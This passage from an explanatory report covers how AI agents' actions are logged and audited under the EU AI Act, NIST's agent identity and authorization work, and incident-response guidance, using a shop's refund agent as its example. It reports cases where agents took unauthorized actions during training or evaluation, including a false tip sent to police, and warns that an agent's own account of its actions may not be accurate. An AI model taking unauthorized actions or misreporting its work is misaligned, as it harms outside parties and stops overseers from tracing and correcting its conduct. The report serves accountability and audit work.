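The shop's customer-service agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act doesn't list answering questions about orders or refunding purchases as high-risk uses. If the shop built an agent to decide which customers may buy on credit, the shop could have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. It would then need logs that serve the purposes in Article 12, whether or not the agent's tools used MCP.

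The Act does not mention tool definitions or require a log entry for every tool call. It lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Although the Act does not explicitly require a company to keep tool definitions, the company might need them to explain why an agent rejected a customer.

In the United States, compliance with NIST's work on agents is voluntary. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary, describes the programme that NIST launched on 17 February 2026 to promote industry-led standards and open protocols. The commentary claims that the programme turns the risk from agents into a compliance obligation, but it also predicts that NIST will coordinate rather than mandate. A contract or a later law could make NIST's guidelines binding, but the initiative doesn't.

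Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) address the auditor's questions more directly in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with industry. They ask for public comment on how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof form, how to tie those actions to a person's authorization, and whether permissions can change when an agent gains new tools. The draft discusses tools and MCP, but not the tool definitions that a model reads.

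NIST followed this with ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for agents with their own identities, minimal and temporary access, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. The summary doesn't mention tool definitions. It adds that NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come, and in November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

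If the shop followed these principles, its agent would have its own identity at the payments company, and the auditor could trace the refund to that agent. She would still need another record to find out which description of `issue_refund` the model received.

### Incidents and surveys

An investigation can begin long after the incident. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or evaluation. His own count is over 80, and about half of the incidents affected an outside party. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it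 happened.

A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no logs left to examine in either case. The six-month retention period in the EU AI Act would have been long enough for both.

The Mitiga co-founder recommends treating an agent's report of its own actions as a claim, and using the log of the system that received the request as evidence. At the shop, that means the payments company's log. He criticizes incident guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 because it lists monitoring for the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not for accounts and access tokens. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the guidance as voluntary and aimed at training and evaluation, so it wasn't written mainly for companies like the shop. The co-founder's company stands to gain if customers monitor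 accounts more closely, but his advice fits the refund because the key's use is the only trace of it outside the developer's control.

These cases are not evidence that locally defined tools delay investigations. The agents were in training or evaluation, and the delays could have had other causes, such as slow detection or disclosure. An investigator could attribute a delay to a local tool only by identifying the tool, the record missing because the tool's calls bypassed a mediator, and the time lost as a result.

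Surveys of how many agents companies leave unmonitored also need caution. Most come from companies that sell monitoring, and they share the gateway's counting problem, since a security manager can report only the agents they know about. Scans avoid that problem but often measure something other than monitoring. The InfoQ article cites a March 2026 scan by Adversa AI, a security company, which found that 38% of more than 500 MCP servers had no authentication on critical endpoints. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't measure what share of a company's own agents' actions go unrecorded. The shop could learn more by comparing one month of refunds at the payments company with its own traces.
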